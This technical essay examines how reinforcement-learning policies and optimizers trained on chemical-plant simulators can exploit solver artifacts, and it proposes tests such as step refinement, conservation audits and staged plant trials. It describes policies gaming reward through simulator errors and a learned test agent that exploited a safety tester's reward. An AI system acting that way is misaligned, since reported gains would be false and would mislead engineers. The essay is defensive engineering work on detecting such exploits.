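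The direction of the change also suggests a hidden crossing. Austbø varied one setting at a time around his own best design and found that raising the suction pressure saved power but brought the curves closer together. An optimizer whose checks missed the points where the curves were closest would be expected to choose a higher suction pressure, as this one did. However, Wahl and Løvseth do not report testing the unusual design on a finer grid. Their results show that the optimum depended on a numerical setting, but only Barton reports that designs found this way were infeasible.

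Limits on the settings did not prevent the shift. The optimizer could choose suction pressures between 2 and 6 bar and discharge pressures between 10 and 20 bar, and the unusual design lies well inside both ranges. The coarse grid only halved the time per evaluation. The finer model needed roughly 0.1 seconds, so 50,000 evaluations would take 83 minutes instead of 42. A dynamic simulator would probably take longer per step, but doubling the computing time is reasonable if it removes a known error.

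The code between the optimizer and HYSYS had to correct errors in the composite curves. HYSYS occasionally added a point beyond the end of the curves and sometimes left out points that lay close together. Wahl and Løvseth's program deleted the extra points and filled each gap by copying a neighbouring value. They reason that with many segments the error is small and affects only one constraint. With ten segments, a copied value could represent a much larger part of the exchanger.

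A dynamic simulator would probably not reproduce this fault in the same form. The steady-state models calculate how much heat the exchanger must transfer and check the temperatures afterwards. Dynamic models commonly divide the exchanger into well-mixed zones and calculate the heat flow in each from the temperature difference, so heat flows backwards if the temperatures cross. Coarse zones tend to underestimate heat recovery. If two streams have equal heat-capacity flows and the exchanger's conductance is ten times that flow, the exact heat recovery is 91%, while ten well-mixed zones give 83%. A policy trained on this model might use too much power but would not gain from physically impossible heat transfer.

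### Which errors a constraint makes profitable

Engineers can constrain a heat exchanger by requiring a minimum temperature difference or by capping its conductance, UA, which is the heat transferred per kelvin of temperature difference and roughly measures the exchanger's size. *Impact of problem formulation on LNG process optimization* (Austbø and Gundersen, 2016) compared four ways of writing the constraint for the PRICO process. Only a cap on UA made the best use of the heat-transfer area. The common minimum-difference constraint caused a significant energy penalty, but the UA cap made the optimization harder and lowered its success rate.

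The choice of constraint also determines which numerical errors the optimizer can exploit. It gains under a minimum-difference rule if the grid misses the narrowest point, and under a cap on UA if the grid underestimates the required UA, which is the sum over the exchanger of heat transferred divided by temperature difference. Suppose the difference is 2 kelvin at both ends of a segment and dips smoothly to 1 kelvin in the middle. The coarse grid gives a required UA of 0.50 megawatts per kelvin for each megawatt transferred, but the true value is 0.79, or 57% more.

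Barton's results indicate how much an optimizer could gain from such an error. His optimized plant used 19.25 megawatts with a cap of 12 megawatts per kelvin and 17.55 megawatts with a cap of 20. If dips like the one above were hidden along the whole exchanger, a nominal cap of 12 would in effect be almost 19, and the optimized design could show a false power saving of about 8%. This is a constructed extreme, since a real design would have such dips only in places.

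Real improvements can be smaller than that. Austbø calculated the work lost in a simple heat exchanger that cools a stream from 200 to 100 kelvin. With a uniform temperature difference of 2 kelvin between the streams, the loss was 3.03 kilowatts. Making the difference proportional to temperature, with the same UA, reduced the loss by 4%, to 2.91 kilowatts. A numerical error of a few percent could therefore hide an improvement of this size or produce a false one.

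Numerical errors seem to obstruct conventional optimizers more often than they reward them. The optimizers in these studies estimate how power and constraints respond to tiny changes in each setting. Austbø found that these responses were noisy because the points on the composite curves moved whenever the refrigerant's temperature range changed. Interpolating onto a fixed set of temperatures and adding points where the refrigerant changed phase removed the noise in his example. Reinforcement learning does not need such precise derivatives of the simulator, so noise that stops a conventional optimizer may not stop a trained policy from exploiting the simulator's errors.

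Simpler thermodynamic models do not always overestimate performance. *Optimization of a single expander LNG process* (2015) compared an ideal-gas model of a nitrogen refrigerant with a standard equation of state and found good agreement when the minimum temperature difference was small. In the wider set of nitrogen processes in Austbø's thesis, the models agreed in only a limited number of cases. The rigorous model led to the better design in most cases, so optimizing with the simpler model left real savings unrealized. If a model underestimates performance for every design, it will also underestimate the performance of the design that optimization selects.

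### Reinforcement learning on simulated plants

Published control studies report less about numerical error than the liquefaction papers do. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, trained a policy on a detailed dynamic model of a vinyl acetate plant with a reactor, a distillation column and recycle streams. The policy read seven sensors and adjusted the target of one pressure controller every minute for 30 minutes. After a sudden 20% rise in ethylene feed pressure, it restored the vaporizer pressure within a few minutes, while the plant's standard controller had not done so by the end of the run.

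For each minute, the reward was

max(0, 1 − 50|s − σ|)

where s is the measured pressure and σ its normal value of 0.784. The policy therefore earned nothing if the pressure was more than 2.6% from normal, and it could earn at most 30 points in a run. With this reward, an artifact is useful only if it makes the pressure appear to settle faster, for example because a long integration step damps a real oscillation. The paper does not name the integrator or its step, and the policy's only tests took place in the same simulator. One of these varied the size, speed and timing of the pressure change at random, which tests the policy against new disturbances but not against a different solution of the equations.

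Kubosawa and colleagues intended a human operator to review each procedure along with an explanation of why it should work. This review helps guard against a poor choice of equipment. But the explanation comes from rules such as "if the ethylene feed pressure increases, the flow increases", and it covers which controller to adjust, not how far to adjust it. A procedure that relied on a numerical error could therefore still have a sensible explanation.

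In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the coolant valve of a stirred reactor whose feed temperature fluctuates. The policy received only the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. The reward also depended on the reactant concentration, which is hard to measure in real time, so the simulator supplied that value. The policy earned an average reward of −0.84 per step, compared with −0.90 for a neural network fitted to the best steady operating points.

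Zhuo and colleagues report a simulation step of 10 seconds but do not name the integrator. The step seems adequate for their parameters. At full coolant flow, the jacket has a time constant of about 74 seconds, and the reactor responds more slowly. After one step, even explicit Euler would leave 86.5% of a disturbance in the jacket temperature, while the exact solution would leave 87.4%.

The trained policy's small lead over the rival network could come from adapting to integration error. The rival cannot have adapted to it, because it was fitted only to steady states, where all rates of change are zero and the length of the integration step has no effect. Running both again with a one-second step would show whether the lead remains. Zhuo and colleagues tested a different kind of mismatch by reducing the simulated reactor's volume from 7.08 to 6.90 cubic metres and letting the policy continue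 to learn. They call the modified reactor the actual process, but it is still a simulation, presumably with the same integrator.

Bloor and colleagues' PC-Gym provides an indirect check. It simulates the plant with an integrator from CasADi or JAX, two numerical software libraries, while the benchmark controller plans its actions with orthogonal collocation, which approximates the solution between actions with polynomials. A policy that gained heavily from the integrator's errors could therefore outscore the benchmark. No policy did so in the reactor test, which is evidence against a large exploit there. A small exploit could have gone unnoticed, because it would only have narrowed the gap between the policy's score and the benchmark's.

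In the extraction column, where a gas removes a dissolved substance from a liquid, the most successful policy repeatedly changed the gas flow while the benchmark controller held it constant, yet the two tracked the target almost equally well. Both the reactor and the column tests set the penalty for control moves to zero, so unnecessary changes in gas flow went unpenalized. This is a simpler explanation than the policy exploiting the simulator.

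The stable results for the column also imply that PC-Gym uses either integration steps shorter than one action or a better method than explicit Euler. Each action lasts an hour, and the substance moves between liquid and gas at a rate constant of 5 per hour, so a single explicit Euler step per action would reverse any disturbance in the liquid and make it at least four times as large.

| Study | What the policy sets | Time step | Integrator | Test of the policy |
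|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubosawa and colleagues, vinyl acetate plant | One controller target | 1 minute per action | Not named | Same simulator, varied disturbances |
| Bloor and colleagues, reactor | Coolant temperature, 295–302 K | 25 seconds per action | CasADi or JAX | Same simulator, against a benchmark controller |
| Bloor and colleagues, extraction column | Liquid and gas flows | 1 hour per action | CasADi or JAX | Same simulator, against a benchmark controller |
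| Zhuo and colleagues, reactor | Valve opening, 0 to 1 | 10 seconds per simulation step | Not named | Simulator with a 2.5% smaller reactor |

*Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control for chemical plants* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) presents a control framework designed to handle differences in behaviour between the training simulator and the real plant. Like the continual correction on the methanol column, such a framework could mask a modest solver error, so a successful transfer would not rule one out.

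### Two readings of the sparse record

None of these control studies reports a policy exploiting a solver artifact. Such exploits may be rare in process control because policies have limited actions and plants respond slowly. The studies offer some support for this explanation. PC-Gym's coolant temperature can vary by only 7 kelvin, and Zhuo's integration step is about a seventh of the jacket's time constant. Kubosawa's policy acts once a minute on a controller that already partly regulates the pressure.

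Alternatively, exploits may occur but go unseen because few researchers run tests that could reveal them. The two liquefaction studies support this explanation. Both varied the resolution of the exchanger and found that the optimum could change. The error was present at steady state, so slow dynamics gave no protection, and ordinary pressure limits did not exclude the unusual design. However, two studies of one process can't show how common such errors are, and steady-state optimization is a different task from control.

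The absence of reported exploits is weak evidence that they are rare, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. Suppose there are 100 control studies, and 2% of them run a test that would expose an exploit. If 20% of trained policies contained one, the chance that no study would have reported any is still 67%. If only 1% did, the chance is 98%. The absence of reports is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate. If half the studies ran such a test, the chances would be about 0.003% and 61%, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence that exploits are rare. The strength of the evidence thus depends on the share of studies that test, and none of the three training studies in the table reports replaying a policy with a different integrator or step length.

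If narrow action limits and slow dynamics keep policies from exploiting simulator errors, most policies should earn nearly the same reward after an engineer shortens the integration step or tightens the flash tolerance. The exceptions should involve wide action limits, fast equipment or long integration steps. Longer training should make little difference, because most policies would have no error to exploit.

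If exploits are common but undetected, a noticeable share of policies should lose reward in the same replay. The losses should be largest among the policies with the highest training scores and should grow as training continues. They should also appear in slow processes whenever the error persists at steady state, as it does with a false phase split or a mismatch between two enthalpy models. On real plants, such policies would gain less than they did in simulation, and engineers would probably blame the shortfall on the model equations.

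The answer may well depend on the kind of simulator. The first reading is more convincing for small reactor models with smooth equations and adequate step sizes, because their known errors are small and offer little to exploit. It is much less convincing for simulators that solve a flash calculation at every step or switch between property methods. The benchmark studies that support the first reading do not include these simulators, whose errors can be large and long-lasting.

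## Tests for finding exploits before a policy reaches the plant

Engineers can look for exploits by replaying a trained policy with a more accurate solver, but the process-control studies described above do not report doing this. Engineers in neighbouring fields already use numerical verification, conservation checks and staged deployment. The order of the tests below, most of the pass criteria and the plant examples are recommendations based on how the errors arise, and they still need trials on trained plant policies.

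### Replay with smaller steps

To replay a sample of episodes, including those with the highest rewards, the engineer needs their starting states, disturbances, random seeds and actions. The first replay uses the original settings and should reproduce the recorded run. If it doesn't, the replay program has a fault. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports such a fault in published code for a neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot. The evaluation program fed each joint command to the model one step late.

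The engineer then halves the integration step several times while keeping the control interval fixed. Shortening both would also let the policy act more often, which could itself change the reward. Any setting that applies once per step also needs rescaling. For instance, a mass multiplier of 0.99 per one-minute step in HSC Sim becomes about 0.995 per half-minute step.

For the batch reactor with the false yield, replaying the same heating pulse with explicit Euler gives:

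| Steps in the pulse | Computed yield of B | Estimate extrapolated from this run and the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| Exact solution | 36.8% | – |

The last column uses Richardson extrapolation. If halving the step halves the error, doubling the finer result and subtracting the coarser one cancels the error. The first estimate is an implausible 0% because the error is not yet shrinking in proportion to the step.

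Engineers who simulate fluids already use this kind of test. In *VVUQ Intro Module Part 2 Verification* (2025), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes running several time-step sizes as a common way to estimate numerical uncertainty. In its editorial policy, ASME also asks authors to explain when their iterations stop, estimate the remaining error and demonstrate temporal accuracy. *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs* (Weinmeister and Sanjaya, 2024) proposes a revised procedure that estimates the uncertainty in the quantities of interest to the user. For a trained policy, the main quantity of interest is the total reward.

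The society's V&V 20 standard by default uses three solutions to calculate an error band called the grid convergence index. This band can be too narrow, as it is for the runs with two, four and eight steps. The yield changes by 7.8 points and then by 2.9, a ratio of 2.7, although a first-order method should approach a ratio of 2. With the observed ratio and the customary safety factor of 1.25, the band runs from 37.1% to 41.4% and excludes the true yield. With the theoretical ratio of 2, it runs from 35.6% to 42.9% and includes it. The engineer should therefore keep refining the steps until the observed ratio is close to the theoretical one.

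It is reasonable to pass a policy if the last halving of the step size changes its advantage over a rival by less than a tenth. The fast-heating policy clearly fails. Its lead over a policy that spreads the reaction over ten intervals falls from 61 points with one step per interval to about two points with eight.

With an adaptive integrator, the engineer tightens the tolerances by a factor of ten at a time instead of halving the step. The engineer tests the flash tolerance separately, raising the iteration limit so that the calculation can reach the stricter tolerance. If the model divides a heat exchanger into segments, the engineer also tests it with more segments. Changing one setting at a time shows which ones affect the reward.

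This test is practical because it covers far fewer episodes than training. Replaying ten episodes with one, two, four and eight steps, once with the recorded actions and once with the live policy, takes as much integration as 300 ordinary episodes. PC-Gym's training budget for the reactor task is about 833 episodes.

Shortening the solver's step cannot reveal an error that stays the same at every step length, such as a false flash solution or a vapour-pressure formula used outside its range.

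### Recorded actions and the live policy

In their survey, Bloor and colleagues distinguish the best mapping from states to controls, which a policy tries to learn, from the best fixed sequence of controls. Replay therefore has two forms. Open-loop replay applies the recorded actions without adjusting them to the refined simulation, and tests whether their original reward was justified. Closed-loop replay lets the policy respond to the refined simulation and tests how well it would control a plant that followed the model equations accurately.

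Replaying recorded actions and running the live policy can give very different results. Suppose the batch-reactor policy heats for one interval whenever more than 5% of A remains. In the coarse simulator, one pulse consumes all the A, and the policy stops with a yield of 100%. Replaying that pulse in an accurate simulator gives a yield of 36.8%. But 36.8% of the A also remains, so the live policy heats again. After a third pulse, only 5.0% of the A remains, just below the limit, and the policy stops. By then most of the product has turned into waste, and the final yield is 14.9%.

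Feedback can also hide an error that open-loop replay reveals. Suppose refinement changes the computed inflow to a tank by 0.05 cubic metres an hour. With recorded valve settings, the level is off by a full cubic metre after 20 hours and the reward may collapse. A live policy would open the valve slightly and lose almost nothing. The engineer should therefore read the two results together:

| Gain with recorded actions | Gain with live policy | Likely explanation |
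|---|---|---|
| Remains | Remains | The gain does not depend on the refined settings |
| Disappears | Remains | Small differences accumulate, and feedback corrects them |
| Remains | Disappears | The policy responds badly to the more accurate measurements |
| Disappears | Disappears | The gain probably depends on a numerical error |

Some systems amplify tiny differences so strongly that two correct simulations soon disagree. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, applied identical actions to 350 pairs of software releases across 11 simulated environments. In one environment, a cart that balances two linked rods, the two simulations ended far apart in 13 pairs. They differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, and the gap then grew tenfold every 32 steps. The releases used the same physics,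 but the system had amplified a rounding difference.

To avoid this problem, the engineer can restore the recorded state at the start of every control interval, apply the recorded action, and compare only that interval's reward. This shows where in the run the solver's error is large. The full replay is still needed, because small errors can build up. Singh found that models trained to predict one step ahead did so more accurately than models trained on longer runs, but their error was 2.6 times as large after two seconds of simulated walking.

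### Mass, energy and entropy audits

An audit recalculates the balances from logged streams and vessel contents, without relying on the simulator's own balance report. For the flash drum from the opening section, the balance for component i over one interval is

Δnᵢ = ∫ (F zᵢ − Fₗ xᵢ − Fᵥ yᵢ) dt + Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the amount that reactions produce. If the reaction rates themselves are in doubt, the engineer can count atoms of each chemical element, which no reaction creates or destroys. The flows can change within an interval, so the simulator should log running totals for each stream. Flows sampled only at the end of each interval would produce false discrepancies.

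The emptying tank fails this audit, but the reaction example passes it. The reaction example can also pass the energy and entropy audits, because only the reaction rates, and no conservation law, prevent A from turning completely into B. Checking the yield against its theoretical maximum of 36.8% would catch the error, but few plant models have such a simple limit.

The energy audit compares the change in stored energy with the enthalpy of the streams, the heat supplied and any work. The audit must use one enthalpy method for the whole flowsheet, or it will repeat the mismatch between property packages. It would catch the failed flash calculation that returns vapour without the 1.75 megawatts needed to produce it.

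An engineer can judge a discrepancy by converting it into reward. If a policy claims to save 200 kilowatts of heat and the energy balance includes 50 kilowatts from no source, a quarter of the saving may be false. A fixed limit such as 0.1% of the feed might be far too loose for an expensive product and stricter than necessary for cooling water.

Energy can balance even when heat flows from a colder stream to a hotter one. An entropy audit catches this by requiring

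ΔS − ∫ (F s − Fₗ sₗ − Fᵥ sᵥ) dt − ∫ (Q / T_Q) dt ≥ 0

where S is the entropy of the drum's contents, s, sₗ and sᵥ are the entropies per mole of the streams, and T_Q is the temperature at which the heat enters. If a simulated exchanger moves one megawatt from a stream at 300 kelvin to one at 301, the result is −11 watts per kelvin, which is impossible.

An entropy audit of the whole exchanger could miss a temperature crossing in one section. Suppose nine other sections each transfer one megawatt of heat from 302 to 300 kelvin. Together they produce entropy at 199 watts per kelvin, so the total is still well above zero. The engineer has to refine the temperature curves enough to reveal a crossing, then audit each section separately.

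An entropy audit also needs more accurate property data than the simulator used, or it will repeat the simulator's errors. In the earlier example of a liquid that splits only in the model, the decanter separates the feed without work. With the true activity coefficients, this separation needs at least 8 joules of work per mole, so the decanter's result is impossible. But 8 joules per mole is so little that small errors in the audit's own property values would hide the violation.

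Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael show why the engineer should refine the time step before auditing energy. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, integration error alone changes the energy by 0.36% at the standard time step of 0.2 seconds. With that much drift, their energy test could not identify even a 30% error in a mass or length. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to 0.0004% and the test identified errors of 0.1%.

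Keeping a separate result for each conservation law or geometric rule also helps locate a fault. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that one part of the measurement vector broke a geometric rule by far more than the rest. The program read the joint angles after the update but the fingertip position from an earlier stage of the update. The discrepancy was about six parts in a billion, too small to affect training, but a process simulator that reports an old composition with a new flow has the same kind of fault.

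These tests covered mechanical systems. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael list conservation of atoms in chemical reactions among the rules that suit their method, but they did not test it on a chemical plant.

### Phase-stability checks

To check the simulator's flash results, the engineer takes temperatures, pressures and overall compositions from the policy's runs and solves each flash again without using results from earlier steps. Trying several starting estimates and trial phases makes the calculation more likely to find a missing phase. The original result passes if no alternative has a lower Gibbs energy (or, in a closed vessel, a higher entropy) and any two phases in it differ in composition or density.

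Checking every flash could take too long, but a sample is often enough. If 1% of states contain a false split, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The engineer should add the states with the highest rewards and those just before and after a phase appears, because a policy may only briefly visit a fault that raises its reward.

Like any stability test, the check can miss a phase if none of its trial compositions leads to it, and it does not reveal when a predicted split exists only in the property model.

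### Warnings and the reward behind them

For each interval, the simulator should record the reward along with every solver warning, retry, iteration limit reached, fallback value and property call outside its fitted range. It should also record the action the policy requested and the action the simulator carried out. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook with examples from communication networks and drones, recommends logging both actions and plotting each reward component separately.

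The total reward a policy earns in flagged intervals can understate how much of its advantage comes from them. Suppose a policy earns 6,000 points in a 600-minute run, and a conventional controller earns 5,880 under the same disturbances. The policy earns 408 points, about 7% of its reward, in the 30 minutes flagged with a warning. The conventional controller earns 294 points in the same 30 minutes, so they account for 114 points of the policy's 120-point lead, or 95%.

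The more useful measure is therefore the flagged share of the gain:

Σ flagged (rₜ − bₜ) / Σ all (rₜ − bₜ)

where rₜ is the policy's reward in interval t and bₜ is the conventional controller's. If 5% of the intervals produce 95% of the gain, the engineer should solve those intervals again at full accuracy before trusting the policy. The policy passes if it keeps its lead.

Attributing rewards by interval can miss those that arrive later. A policy might fill a tank with false product during a flagged minute and sell it an hour later, when no warning is active. The engineer can test for this by correcting the flagged calculation and continuing the run from the corrected state.

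Many errors, including the false reaction yield, trigger no warning. Warnings can be harmless, so a high share of flagged results is a reason to recalculate but does not prove an exploit.

A neural network simulator may estimate its own uncertainty. In Singh's tests, the disagreement among five network outputs ranked the prediction errors well, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Such an estimate can help an engineer choose which intervals to recalculate, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error.

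### A second simulator and a second property package

Replaying a policy in another simulator can expose faults that refinement leaves in place. Collins and colleagues describe a robotics project in which Eaton and colleagues evolved behaviours for a humanoid robot in one simulator, then ran the successful ones in another to remove those that exploited unrealistic situations. The evolved controllers performed better on the real robot, after a person corrected a problem with its stability.

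Running the whole policy in a second simulator can reveal failures that comparing the two simulators' predictions would miss, because small differences may matter greatly to the policy. Singh tested 18 copies of the legged-robot simulator after further training on data from a separate physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model's behavior better than the original simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed in the physics model. The tests did not involve a real robot.

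To find which part of the simulation a policy exploits, the engineer should change the simulator and the property package separately. Suppose the policy beats the conventional controller by five points in the original simulator. If the lead stays near five in another simulator with the same property package, but falls to one in both simulators with a different package, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the property values. If the lead falls whenever the simulator changes, the policy is more likely to be exploiting errors in the solver or the equipment model.

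Both controllers must run in every combination, because a colder feed or a less efficient column in the second simulator may lower every score without affecting the policy's lead. Wong and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator needs to produce accurate scores, and that methods that rank highly in simulation should also rank highly on real hardware.

Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence when they share data. Two commercial packages may use the same vapour-pressure constants for ethanol or take interaction parameters from the same set of experiments, in which case both will reproduce any error in those values. The engineer should compare the sources of the parameters that affect the reward most, which takes less work than comparing whole databanks.

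Disagreement also doesn't show which simulator is right. A policy for the methanol–water drum might lose its advantage under the Peng–Robinson equation because that model is unsuitable for the mixture, in which case rejecting the policy would be a mistake. A laboratory measurement at the disputed temperature, pressure and composition can resolve the disagreement better than a third simulator can.

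### Searching for exploits on purpose

The tests so far examine behaviour that one policy learned. An engineer can also search for faults directly, starting with simple scripted actions before any training. Bista recommends trying random, inactive, greedy, cautious and deliberately bad policies, and fixing the simulator if any produces an impossible result. Useful scripts for a plant would keep a tank nearly empty, reverse a heater at every step, or hold the pressure at the edge of the two-phase region. The first script would expose the false product from the emptying tank within minutes.

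Reinforcement learning can extend the search. The engineer trains a second policy and rewards it for actions that score much better in the ordinary simulator than in an accurate one:

search reward = ordinary reward − accurate reward

Both simulators receive the same actions. If the accurate one takes eight times as long to run as the other, each search episode takes nine times as long as an ordinary episode, so the search may have to focus on one unit at a time.

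In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used a related method to test the collision-avoidance system of a mobile factory robot. Their learning program controlled a simulated worker and tried to cause collisions that revealed a safety flaw. The better of two versions found more collisions than random movement did in 24 of 27 comparisons. However, it often found similar collisions, and their variety was only slightly greater than with random movement.

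The other version rewarded the worker at every moment for being close to the moving robot, and the worker exploited this by repeatedly stepping in front of the robot, triggering an emergency stop and stepping away. Huck and colleagues solved this by rewarding only the highest risk reached during a run, which also shortened the computing time by 19% to 61%. A search on a plant simulator should use both kinds of reward, because a search for the single largest error would miss a small false gain that lasts all day, which may be worth more than a large one that lasts a second.

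*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the idea further for learned simulators by training a critic to find the regions where the simulator is wrong, then improving the simulator there. In a demonstration, an agent had to cross a wall through a narrow gap with complex wind. The critic identified the gap as a weak region, and further training reduced the error there. A process engineer could similarly run new flash calculations or take new measurements at the conditions that a search finds most profitable.

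When a search finds no exploits, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. A sensible minimum is as many episodes as the original policy had in training. The engineer should repeat the search after each repair, because the repaired fault may have kept the search from finding the next most rewarding one.

### Conventional controllers and surprising gains

A conventional controller helps the engineer judge how much improvement is plausible. Bloor and colleagues treat PC-Gym's benchmark controller as a performance ceiling because it is given the exact model and future disturbances. They define the optimality gap as the benchmark's reward minus the policy's reward. A negative gap means the policy beat the benchmark, which should trigger an investigation but does not prove an exploit. In the reactor test, the benchmark plans only 17 steps ahead in a 60-step episode,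 so a policy that plans further could legitimately beat it.

Simple controllers can be hard for trained policies to beat. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) tested 96 combinations of training settings on a chemical batch process. Even the best policy that controlled the process directly took longer per batch, on average, than the baseline recipe. If a policy suddenly beats a well-tuned recipe by 20%, the improvement therefore needs an explanation, especially if earlier policies struggled to match the recipe.

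The comparison should include quantities that are not part of the reward. In an invented example from Bista, a network controller raises its reward from 14.2 to 18.7, but the delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of traffic rises from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds. For a plant, such quantities might include valve wear, the purity of an unsold stream and the distance from a safety limit.

A process expert should then explain the gain in physical terms and name a measurement that would confirm it. If the explanation is that the policy saves steam by running the column at lower pressure, the expert should also be able to estimate the saving from the mixture's relative volatility. If the estimate is 3% and the simulator shows 12%, the other 9 percentage points need another explanation. The engineer can also replay the run without the suspicious action to see whether the gain disappears.

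Expert review works best on large or strange gains. A 2% improvement caused by a slightly wrong heat capacity may look plausible, so the expert would have no reason to question it.

### Trials on the plant

*The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a research robot, notes that learning directly on hardware avoids simulator exploits. An untrained policy cannot learn that way on a production plant. Staged trials give a policy real measurements while limiting the damage from a bad decision.

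Bista describes a deployment sequence for software systems. After checks in simulation and on held-out scenarios, the policy runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data but does not control anything. The policy then controls a small part of the system in a canary release, and engineers return to the old controller if a measurement crosses a set limit. Monitoring continues after full deployment.

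In shadow mode, the policy recommends actions from live plant data while the existing controller runs the plant. This can show whether sensor delays and missing values affect the policy's recommendations. It reveals little about an exploit, because the existing controller keeps the plant away from the conditions the policy would choose. But engineers can read the recommendations, and if the policy constantly recommends an unfamiliar pressure, the conditions at that pressure need testing.

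An advisory stage should come next, in which the policy recommends new conditions and operators decide whether to follow each recommendation. When they do, they move the plant only part of the way towards those conditions. Before each move, the engineer records the simulator's predictions for purity, heat use and temperature, and how large an error in them would stop the trial. Recording this limit in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result.

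Each successful stage supports only a modest next step. The ethanol vapour-pressure equation, for example, was nearly right at 97.5 °C but clearly wrong at 183 °C, so a trial at the lower temperature could agree with the simulator without revealing the error at the higher one.

If the advisory trial succeeds, the policy can control one setting within narrow limits while the existing safety systems remain independent of it. Alternating between the policy and the conventional controller, by batch or by day, prevents a change in feed or catalyst from favouring one of them. The policy passes if the measured gain matches the prediction within the trial's uncertainty. If the gain is missing, the engineer will need the earlier tests to find out whether the solver, the property data or the equipment model caused the discrepancy.

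### Which tests find which errors

No single test covers every kind of error. In the table, "sometimes" means the result depends on the particular fault or on data the engineer may not have.

| Test | Integration error | False or unfinished flash | Property error | Fallback value | Missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with smaller steps and tighter tolerances | Yes | Unfinished, yes; false, rarely | No | Sometimes | No |
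| Mass and energy audits | Tank, yes; reaction yield, no | Sometimes | Only mismatches between packages | Often | No |
| Entropy audit | Rarely | Sometimes | With independent property data | Sometimes | No |
| Phase-stability check | No | Yes, if the trial phases are adequate | No | If it gives a false phase split | No |
| Warnings and reward attribution | Rarely | If the solver reports it | If it lies outside a recorded range | Yes, if logged | No |
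| Second simulator | Usually | Usually | Only with different property data | Usually | If the second model includes it |
| Second property package | No | Sometimes | Yes, unless the data are shared | Rarely | No |
| Deliberate search | Yes, with an accurate reference | With a reliable flash as reference | With better property data | Yes | No |
| Conventional controller and expert review | Large gains only | Large gains only | Large gains only | Large gains only | Sometimes |
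| Staged plant trial | As a missing gain | As a missing gain | As a missing gain | As a missing gain | Yes, if the trial reaches it |
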